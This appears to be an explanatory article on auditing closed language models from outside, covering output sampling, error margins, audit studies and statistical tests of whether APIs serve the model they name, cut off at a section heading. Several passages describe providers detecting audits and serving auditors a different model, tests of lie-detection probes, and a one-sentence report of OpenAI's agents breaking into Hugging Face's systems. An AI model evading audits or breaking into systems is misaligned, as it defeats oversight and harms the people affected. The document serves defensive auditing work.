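# Measuring a closed AI model's default behaviour from outside, and tracing its causes

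## The default output distribution and how outsiders sample it

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build chatbots on these models. Their strongest models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training data and the instructions the model runs with to itself. Outside auditors, people who test a model with only the access that ordinary users or paying developers have, can still send it prompts and count how often it recommends a particular brand, leans towards one political party or refuses a request. They sometimes also try to learn why.

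An auditor learns little from one answer, because the same prompt can produce a different answer the next time. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six commercial models for six random numbers between 1 and 49, 200 times each. Each request started a new conversation through the API, the paid connection that software uses to send prompts to a model. The requests used four wordings, one of which was "Pick six lottery numbers between 1 and 49." OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna received that wording 50 times and returned only two different sets of numbers, one of them in 96% of its answers. xAI's grok-4.5 returned nine sets, the most common in 72% of its answers. Across all four wordings, each model's most common set made up between 22.5% and 68% of its valid answers. A fair lottery of this type has nearly 14 million possible tickets, and the chance of even one repeat in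 200 draws is about one in 703.

The answers to a prompt form a distribution, which in this case is very lopsided. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of brands' visibility in AI answers, and did not check whether the repeated answers were stored replies that the providers were reusing. But other tests also found lopsided distributions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked a model 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of the answers. When they explicitly ruled out 42, the model gave 37 in 52% of the answers. Five other model families each favoured one number too: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

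### Why repeated answers differ

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into next-token probabilities. If z(v) is the score of token v and τ is a number known as the temperature, the probability of v is

p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. The serving software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Take three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the leading token rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 51%. Every token that the software draws becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores, so one unlikely draw near the beginning can send the whole answer elsewhere.

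Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Companies often do not disclose these settings, but their effects can be detected in the output. When Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, repeatedly asked ChatGPT to report the roll of a twenty-sided die, only 14 of the 20 numbers came up. From four prompts of this sort, they estimated that ChatGPT was using top-p sampling with p near 0.81. They could not confirm the estimate, which assumed that ChatGPT's underlying probabilities resembled those of an older model. They also listed other mechanisms that could produce similar results, including stored answers, reused random seeds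 and a router that sends each request to one of several models.

On some of the newest models, developers can no longer lower the temperature to get steadier answers. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. For an earlier release on Amazon's cloud, the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* model card.

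An auditor of default behaviour loses little by this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes what is being measured. Suppose a model's chance of answering "true" varies evenly from one third to one across a set of true-or-false questions, averaging two thirds. At temperature zero the model always gives the more likely answer, so every chance above one half becomes one, every chance below it becomes zero, and the average rises to three quarters.

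Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3, a model with public weights, at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order depends on how many other users' requests the server is processing at the time. After the engineers rewrote the software to keep the order constant, all 1,000 texts matched. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces similar differences to the number and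 type of chips, and finds them most pronounced in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

### What the word "default" has to fix

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, treat a language model as a mapping that assigns to each prompt x a probability distribution S(x) over possible outputs. That describes one prompt at a time. Users send millions of different ones, and a statement about what a model does by default has to average over them. The prompt population is the full set of prompts, with their frequencies, that the auditor wants to describe. If π(x) is the share of prompt x in that population, answers of kind a have the overall rate

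D(a) = Σ π(x) · S(x)(a),

with the sum over all prompts x. The collection of these rates is the default output distribution: how often a deployed model gives each kind of answer when users ask in ordinary ways and change no settings.

The shares π(x) can affect the result as much as the model does. When asked "Give me six different random numbers between 1 and 49", grok-4.5 produced 36 different sets in 50 answers, and the most common set made up 8% of answers. With the word "lottery" in the prompt, the most common set made up 72%. The model's pooled figure of 22.5% is for an equal mix of four English wordings, and nobody knows whether real users use a similar mix.

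S stands for one system at one time. "Default output distribution" therefore has no definite meaning until the auditor fixes the model version, the date, the system prompt, the tools the model can use, the language, the account and the sampling settings. The version matters because companies revise models under the same name. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found large changes between two dated versions of the same commercial model. The date matters even if the version does not change. In *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for repeated queries, Żatuchin points out that a provider can alter its routing, safety layers or numerical precision without announcing a new version. (The protocol's first edition contained results from synthetic data, which Żatuchin has since withdrawn, but the point about unannounced changes does not depend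 on them.) The auditor also needs to record settings left at their defaults. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium reasoning effort unless the developer specifies otherwise, and Claude Fable 5.2 at high, so requests that omit the setting run the two models at different effort levels.

Żatuchin's lottery test is unusually well documented. The record includes the time of the calls (09:05 to 09:08 UTC on 1 September 2026), the model names that the companies' servers returned, and the fact that the requests set no temperature. But the providers do not disclose their default sampling settings, and the French company Mistral's server returned only "mistral-large-latest", a label for whichever version is newest.

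### The layers of a deployed system

The model is one of several components that together produce the answer a user sees. Any of them can introduce a skew, meaning a departure of the output distribution from a stated standard of comparison. The standard is obvious for lottery numbers, since every ticket should be equally likely, but an auditor has to choose and defend one for political opinions or product recommendations.

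A model is first pretrained to predict very large amounts of text. It picks up whatever that text repeats, and choices about what to leave out also affect its behaviour. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) cites research showing that filters for harmful content disproportionately remove text by or about minority groups. Outsiders cannot see or change a closed model's training text, but they can investigate it indirectly by varying the language and subject of their prompts, or by searching public text collections for material that the company probably used.

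Post-training covers all training after pretraining that shapes behaviour, including fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning from rewards. Researchers can isolate its effect when they have the base model, which is the model before post-training. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares the exact probabilities that base and tuned models assign to whole numbers. The tuned models, unlike the base models, systematically avoided round numbers when asked to choose arbitrarily. Makers of closed models rarely offer the base version. Their customers can compare one release with the next, but a new release may change the pretraining, the post-training and the serving software at once.

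The system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the company places before the user's message. Developers using an API can write their own or send none, so they can measure the effect of any system prompt. Ordinary users of the chat interface (the app or website) always get the company's prompt. Ippolito and colleagues met a related obstacle in early ChatGPT, which rewrote each typed prompt into a conversation format before the model received it.

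Some systems search the web before they answer, which gives outsiders more to examine. A user can often turn the search on or off, save the links in the answer and repeat the question a week later, but cannot see the pages that the system read and did not cite, or the ranking that selected them. Perplexity's sonar, one of the six models in the lottery test, retrieves web pages by default, while the other five received no search settings. Żatuchin therefore warns against inferring a single mechanism behind all six results.

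Personalization changes answers according to what the system has stored or inferred about the user. An auditor can test for this by opening new accounts, building up a history in some of them, turning memory off where the product allows it, or connecting from another country, but can observe the system's inferences only through their effect on the answers. Fresh API calls remove most personalization, which makes experiments cleaner but less like what a long-standing user of the app experiences.

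Filters are separate software that blocks or replaces a model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 that can decline a request. The developer then receives a refusal marker with a category, which makes these blocks easy to count. A developer can also have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, answer the declined requests, but a tally of the answers then mixes output from two models. In a chat window without such labels, a user may be unable to tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal.

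### How many prompts, and how many repeats

An auditor with a budget for 1,000 answers could send 50 prompts 20 times each or 500 prompts twice each. The two designs cost about the same but differ greatly in precision.

Suppose the auditor draws m prompts at random from the population, sends each one k times and counts how often the answers show some feature. Each prompt has its own underlying rate. Let B be the variance of these rates between prompts, and W the average variance of single answers within a prompt. The variance of the overall average is then

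variance = B/m + W/(mk).

This is Miller's formula in different notation, and it follows from the law of total variance. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, but adding repeats shrinks only the second.

A feature that appears in 60% of answers might have a between-prompt variance B of 0.09 and a within-prompt variance W of 0.15. (For a yes-or-no feature, B and W always add up to the rate times one minus the rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.) With 50 prompts and 20 repeats of each, the variance of the estimated rate is 0.09/50 + 0.15/1,000 = 0.00195. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.044, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about ±8.7 percentage points. An auditor who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would calculate the variance as 0.24/1,000 and report a margin of ±3.0 points. With 500 prompts and two repeats of each, which is still 1,000 answers, the true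 margin is about ±3.6 points.

| Prompts × repeats | 95% margin | Worth this many independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 20 | 8.7 points | 123 |
| 100 × 10 | 6.4 points | 229 |
| 250 × 4 | 4.4 points | 471 |
| 500 × 2 | 3.6 points | 727 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 3.0 points | 1,000 |

With 50 prompts, the margin would still be 8.3 points even with infinitely many repeats. But an auditor needs at least two repeats per prompt to estimate B and W separately, and the split between them shows differences that the average hides. A model that gives the feature 60% of the time on every prompt has the same average as one that always gives it on 60% of prompts and never on the rest. If a user repeats a prompt, the feature will often appear in one answer and not the other with the first model, but this will never happen with the second. Repeats are also useful because good prompts cost money to collect. If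 a new prompt costs c times as much as one more answer, the most efficient number of repeats per prompt is the square root of cW/B, which is about four in this example when c is 10.

The size of B depends on the subject. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), four models answered 402 test questions, each in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. For a given question, one answer was right and the other wrong more often when the two answers came from different wordings than when they came from the same one. That experiment measured correctness, so an auditor of opinions or recommendations would need a pilot study to find B and W for those.

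The formula can also understate the uncertainty when the sample is small or the prompts are related. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* demonstrates that standard error bars based on the central limit theorem (CLT), like these, are usually far too narrow for samples as small as fifty prompts, so the 8.7 points may be too low. Five hundred prompts that fill in ten templates also carry less information than 500 separate ones. For one reading test whose 9,622 questions came from 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

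Most important, the formula assumes that the auditor drew the prompts at random from a stated population. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed list of questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The same distinction applies to a skew. If the auditor's claim covers only those 50 prompts, the term B/m drops out and the margin falls to 2.4 points. If the claim is about users, B/m must stay, and it is valid only if the prompts were drawn at random. A researcher who writes 50 prompts because they seem likely to provoke a slanted answer has no population to generalize to. Writing 500 more prompts the same way would shrink the calculated margin without reducing the selection bias.

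### Audit studies and the claims they can support

Counting answers shows how often something happens. To find out whether a feature of the request affects the answers, auditors run an audit study, in which they send matched requests that differ only in that feature and compare the responses. They borrowed this design from civil-rights groups and social scientists, who in the 1960s and 1970s sent pairs of testers, alike in every relevant respect except race, to ask about the same flat or apply for the same job, and compared how landlords and employers treated them.

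Harvey and colleagues credit Sandvig and colleagues with first proposing algorithm audits as a research method in 2014. Sandvig's group focused on online platforms, and mainly on tests that need no inside access, in which researchers query a system repeatedly with varied inputs and check whether it performs differently for different groups. Their designs included "sock puppet" audits, where software poses as users, and collaborative audits, where real people contribute what they see. In a 2021 survey of the field, Metaxa and colleagues described the aim as drawing conclusions from a system's outputs about its hidden workings and its effects on the world. Harvey and colleagues applied the method to chatbots by testing Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with requests in several dialects of English. Rufus gave lower-quality responses to the minoritized dialects, and typing errors widened the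 gap.

The weak point of the design is the matching. Earlier audits of dialect bias paired tweets in African American English with crowdworkers' "translations" into standard English. Harvey and colleagues found that the workers had also made the text more formal and deleted swear words. Among the pairs that their search for common swear words turned up, more than a tenth had more swear words in the original than in the translation. Rude prompts tend to draw ruder answers, so a difference in the responses could come from the swearing instead of the dialect.

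Good matching makes the estimate more precise. The auditor subtracts one response from the other within each pair, which cancels whatever makes a prompt unusual in both versions and so removes much of B. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, worked this out for comparisons of two models on the same questions, where the algebra is the same. On a coding test of 164 problems, pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers reduced the smallest difference that would count as significant from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Wang also found that in paired comparisons the variation between repeated answers is typically larger than the variation between questions. Repeats therefore help more in an audit study than in a survey of default behaviour.

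An auditor can make three kinds of claim from a result, and each needs its own evidence. The most modest is that the sample is skewed. The lottery test establishes this firmly, because none of the 20,000 simulated fair lotteries for each sample size was as concentrated as any of the six models.

To claim that users encounter the skew, a study also needs prompts that resemble what people type, sent to the system they use. Żatuchin's calls took three minutes, used four English wordings and went through an API, so the result may not hold in an app with its own instructions and memory. The same doubt applies to the dialect audits, because they used tweets, which were not written to a chatbot.

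Attributing the skew to a specific stage or decision is harder still. Żatuchin declines to do so, and lists memorised text, sampling settings, prompt wording, retrieval, routing and stored answers as possible causes that the test could not tell apart. Access to base models helps rule out some causes, but not enough to settle on one. The comparison in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* traces the avoidance of round numbers to post-training in the models studied, but its explanation, that the post-training data carry human habits of choosing numbers, remains a hypothesis.

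## Testing whether an API serves the model it names

An auditor who publishes a result about "Llama 3.1 70B" or "Claude Opus 4.6" relies on the company running the server to name the model correctly, and usually can't check this directly. Several companies often sell access to the same model. Amazon and Groq, for example, both run copies of Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. Large models are expensive to run, so a provider has a motive to compress the model or send some requests to a cheaper one. If it does this without telling customers, an audit of that endpoint (one provider's address for one model) describes something other than the model it names.

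In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test statistically whether an API serves the model it names. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to a trusted reference copy and to the API. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the reference answers prompt x with text y, and Q(y|x) the same probability for the API. The null hypothesis is that P and Q are equal on every prompt in the auditor's chosen population. This is a two-sample problem because the auditor sees only texts sampled from P and Q, not the distributions themselves. Outsiders more often check an API by its benchmark score, but those checks tend to use only the model's most likely answer and so miss the rest of the distribution.

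### Comparing two piles of text

Counting identical answers does not work for long texts, because almost none appear twice. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 10^255 possible texts of 50 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore use a kernel, a function k that gives a similarity score to any two texts. The distance between the two distributions for a given prompt is the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD):

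MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2·E[k(y, z)].

Here y and y′ are independent answers from the reference model, z and z′ are independent answers from the API, and E stands for the average. (Some authors use the name only for the square root of this quantity.) If the API serves the reference model, answers from different sources are as similar on average as answers from the same source, so the terms cancel. With several prompts, the auditor averages the result over them.

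The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. Suppose each word is one token, the reference produced "The cat sat down" and "The cat sat still", and the API produced "The dog ran off" and "The dog ran away". The two reference sentences match at three positions, so they score 3, as do the two API sentences. A reference sentence and an API sentence share only "The", so each such pair scores 1. The estimated MMD is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 4.

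A permutation test shows whether 4 is surprisingly large. If both piles came from one distribution, the labels "reference" and "API" would be arbitrary, and shuffling them should give similar values. Four sentences can form two pairs in three ways, one of which is the observed split. The other two each put a cat sentence with a dog sentence, so the similarity within each pair is 1, the average across pairs is 2, and the estimate is 1 + 1 − 2 × 2 = −2. An estimate can be negative even though the true MMD cannot. The p-value is the share of arrangements that give a value at least as large as the observed one. Here it is one in three, the smallest p-value possible with four sentences. With ten answers from each side, there are 92,378 arrangements, so software tries a random selection of them.

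In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues computed the p-value differently. They drew both piles from the reference 1,000 times and recorded how large the MMD became by chance. The permutation test gave similar results on the two models they tried it on, and it suits outsiders better because it needs no extra reference samples.

Counting matches can't detect differences in how tokens at different positions are combined. The MMD for this kernel is the sum, over all positions and tokens, of the squared difference between the two models' frequencies of that token at that position. A model that answers "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half therefore looks the same as one that answers "yes no" half the time and "no yes" the other half. The kernel is also sensitive to harmless shifts in word position, so "The old cat sat" matches "The cat sat down" only at the first word.

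### What the test detects

The main simulations used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia in one of five languages, with answers of up to 50 tokens. Power is the share of trials in which a test catches a real difference. With an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each side, the median power was 77.4% across models and alterations. The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, and watermarking, which nudges word choice so that software can later recognise the text. Power varied widely:

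| Model | Watermarked | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

The test raised a false alarm in 4% to 6% of trials on these models, so it could barely detect the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Llama-3.1 8B. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were encyclopedia text. It also detected a change of temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 almost every time, so a provider's sampling settings can trigger it as easily as a different model can.

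In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, covering four Llama models. Providers commonly run models at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so an endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from those of Meta's weights at both precisions. Eleven failed: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Each test of one endpoint on one set of prompts cost at most a dollar. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and they declared that interest.

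Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The answers from Perplexity's version were also less varied. Asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, it gave the publisher and year as St. Martin's Press, 1988, in all three published samples, while samples from Meta's weights gave different details each time. An auditor who sampled only Perplexity could have mistaken that repetition for a property of Llama itself.

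A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The test had less power because it flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both versions, and because it had to compare characters instead of tokens. In simulations of the full procedure, it never flagged an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B, and it flagged an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B only 12% of the time. Together AI passed even though it had disclosed that it quantized models.

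### Later tests

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gets more information from each paid request by comparing the API's answer with answers from the auditor's own copy of the model. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the API and 100 from the local copy, then uses the local copy to score all 101 by how unexpected their tokens are. At each position, the local copy ranks the vocabulary from most to least likely, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. If the API's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 local ones, its percentile is 0.73. When the API serves the same model with the same settings, every percentile is equally likely, so the percentiles from a hundred prompts should be evenly spread. If the API's temperature were too low, they would cluster near zero.

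Zhu and colleagues compared the tests on simulated providers that altered a fraction of their answers, and averaged each test's statistical power over all fractions from none to all. On 4-bit copies of Gemma, the rank test averaged 0.39 and MMD 0.21. On 4-bit Llama, they averaged 0.64 and 0.63. No method reached 0.1 on 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. Hidden system prompts that told the model to drop its safeguards were much easier to detect. The rank test averaged at least 0.86 on all of them, and MMD at least 0.75.

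Both tests check whether two distributions are equal, but a customer of a reseller may care only whether the endpoint serves the right model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests for that with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Their numerical answers are obscure enough that models disagree about them, but each model tends to repeat its own answer, even when it is wrong. The auditor asks the official endpoint to propose such facts, keeps those on which its answers stay the same under different settings, and asks again to measure how often its answers change. For Claude Opus 4.6 that rate was 4.3% on 681 questions. The auditor then puts the same questions to the reseller and counts the mismatches. The last step is to calculate how likely that many mismatches would be if the reseller's true mismatch rate were no higher than a cautious upper estimate of the official endpoint's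 rate.

The method caught all 155 substitutions in which one of 16 commercial endpoints was swapped for another that cost the same or less. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an endpoint with itself. It also flagged seven of 28 reseller endpoints on six platforms, and six of those seven were advertised as Claude models. One platform's "Opus 4.6" differed from the reference on 47.9% of questions. Fang and colleagues do not claim to know why the flagged endpoints differ.

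They also ran several tests on genuine endpoints after adding role prompts, retrieved documents or different temperatures. Gao and colleagues' test raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials, while the knowledge test raised none. These are false alarms when checking a model's identity, but many of them may be informative when measuring default behaviour, since a role prompt can change how the system answers ordinary questions. An endpoint can pass the knowledge test and still have a hidden instruction that biases its political answers.

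Monitoring an endpoint for changes requires frequent tests, so each one must be cheap. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a single letter, "x", and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the model's next-token probabilities) that some APIs report. These values vary between calls, so the method compares their averages over two periods using a permutation test. Hourly monitoring of GPT-4.1 would cost $0.14 a year, against $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Chauvin's group followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found, for instance, nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported log probabilities.

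*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) detects model changes using "border inputs", short prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its share of the two rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is too small a change to notice easily. Sampling divides the difference in scores by the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.001 the share rises to 99.995%. To find border inputs, the auditor sends each of many short prompts three times at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different first tokens. The method cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that use only text, and the researchers applied it to 131 endpoints. It needs a temperature at or near zero, which Anthropic's newest models no longer let developers set.

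| Test | What the auditor needs | Usable on closed models? | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from two endpoints, or one endpoint at two dates | Yes | Changes in the distribution of answers, including changed settings |
| Rank-based uniformity | A local copy of the model | No | Similar changes, with one paid call per prompt |
| Knowledge boundary | A trusted official endpoint | Yes | A different model, largely regardless of settings |
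| Log probability tracking | An API that reports log probabilities | Sometimes | Very small changes over time |
| Border inputs | A temperature at or near zero | Where the API allows it | Small changes over time |

### Closed models and the drift dispute of 2023

Outsiders cannot build a reference copy of a closed model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, so they can only compare its outputs with those from another endpoint or with its own earlier outputs.

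Cloud companies also sell some closed models, which gives testers other endpoints to compare. Fang and colleagues used Amazon Bedrock as their reference for Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's cloud for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gao and colleagues couldn't run Llama 3.1 405B themselves because it was too large, so they compared its providers with each other. Such comparisons can't detect an alteration that both endpoints share. Comparing a model's current answers with its past ones requires answers saved before the change, and it can't detect a skew that the model has had since its release.

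The best-known comparison of a closed model with its past versions shows how easily people can misread such results. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

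Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that all the numbers in the test were prime, so a model's score depended only on how often it answered "prime". When they tried composite numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly everything composite. They took this to mean that GPT-4's habitual guess had changed and that it had lost no ability to test for primes. Chen and his co-authors later added composite numbers and still found a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the fall to the June version's weaker response to requests to reason step by step. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites.

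GPT-4's answers changed in both versions of the study, and a two-sample test would have detected the change. The dispute was over what the change meant, and prompts that all had the same correct answer could not settle it.

### Providers who treat auditors differently

All these tests assume that the auditor receives the same service as everyone else. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider a provider that recognises well-known test questions and answers them with the advertised model, while serving ordinary users a cheaper one. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that developers could similarly correct a model's outputs on known test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. In both cases a company decides to treat test cases differently, unlike cases where the model itself recognises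 a test.

A provider can also mix models at random. If a substitute gives a fraction q of the answers, each token frequency moves only a fraction q of the way towards the substitute's. The MMD adds up squared differences, so it shrinks to q² of its value under full substitution. If the provider replaces one answer in five, the MMD is 4% of that value, and the auditor needs many more samples to detect the substitution.

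To make their test look like ordinary customer use, Zhu and colleagues take prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and send each one once. The test has not been tried against a provider that knows how it works. Fang and colleagues make their questions easy to replace, so that an auditor can switch to a new set before a reseller learns to recognise the old one. They simulated resellers that send randomly chosen requests to a substitute model. Two rounds of questions caught 95% of cases once the substitute handled a large enough share of requests. Depending on the pair of models, that share was between 15% and 34% for cheap substitutes and between 22% and 55% for substitutes of the same class.

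These precautions also matter for measuring a skew. If a company has a special route for familiar political questionnaires, an auditor who uses them will learn little about what ordinary users receive, however many answers the auditor collects.

### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues conclude that audits that only query a model, known as black-box audits, are too weak when the stakes are high. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so the results depend on which ones they think of. They also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it if they see only the final output. The paper recommends two further kinds of access. With white-box access, auditors can examine the weights and internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer) and fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, documentation, code and the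 company's own test results, which auditors could use to trace a problem to a dataset or a decision.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much internal access helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. They varied how far into the target model the probe had access, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had. The number of parameters represented the auditor's computing power.

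The first task used 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs, including one for membership in one of two groups. The probe had to estimate the fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for the two groups, from between 4 and 100 queries. With larger probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A bigger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and internal access by only 0.01 to 0.03. Since the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. A skew in a chatbot's answers is also a quantity calculated from outputs.

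The second task simulated a dishonest developer, again using small classifiers, 1,500 in all. The developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the classifier's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the verdict at a similar level of confidence. Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes that saw only the classifier's verdicts stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters they had. On average, access to the raw score behind the verdict raised AUROC by 0.08, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per classifier helped little.

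Only the third task used large language models. It tested how well probes could distinguish lies from honest replies by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. These figures are for lies told on instruction, the type the probes were trained on. On other types of lie, probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one type extra access made them worse.

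These results narrow Casper and colleagues' claim without refuting it. Queries worked well for estimating an average of outputs, but failed completely when the auditor had to establish that those outputs were genuine. It is uncertain how far this applies to chatbots, because two of the three tasks used classifiers with five inputs. The probes also learned from labelled examples of fairness gaps and manipulated answers, which an auditor of a commercial system would not have. The experiments did not test access to training data or company documents, which is the access most relevant to finding the cause of a skew.

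Even invited investigators may get less access than this debate assumes. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to work on seven agreed questions. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

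### Why a detected change does not reveal its cause

A low p-value means that two sets of answers probably came from different distributions. New weights, a new system prompt, a different temperature, compression and faulty software can all cause such a difference. The log probability study does not separate these causes, since any of them could affect users.

Recent incidents cover much of that range. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks and, at the peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to the border-input study by Chauvin and colleagues. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues report in *DiFR* (2025) that the symptoms included Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts. An outsider who saw only those replies might have suspected the training data. The same year, altered system prompts changed how xAI's Grok behaved on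 X. In January 2026, Together AI began sending requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. It had announced the switch, as Chauvin notes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, but software that relied on the old name received no warning.

An auditor can sometimes find the cause by removing a suspected one and running the test again. Zhu and colleagues tested a copy of Mistral 7B served by Hugging Face. MMD flagged it in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in less than a fifth of them. The API was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. After they put the space back, MMD flagged the model in 21% of trials. They could check what the text should have looked like because they had a local copy of Mistral. An outsider testing a closed model can also correct for a missing space, but cannot restore last month's weights or system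 prompt to see whether the old answers return.

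## ChatGPT through the API and in users' own accounts

A model's answers through the API can differ from those in the app that runs on it, even when the API serves exactly the model it names. Auditors usually work through the API because it is cheap and easy to automate, and then publish conclusions about "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which most people know only as apps. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested whether such conclusions hold for the apps. From March to May 2026, they sent identical prompts through both the API and the chat interface to seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash at two levels of reasoning.

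The prompts came from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Six cover general abilities such as arithmetic and common sense. The other three test factual knowledge, social stereotyping and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The sycophancy test, AITA, uses posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model gives a verdict on each post and on a version rewritten to reverse the moral positions, and it fails if both verdicts favour the poster.

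### Holding everything but the route constant

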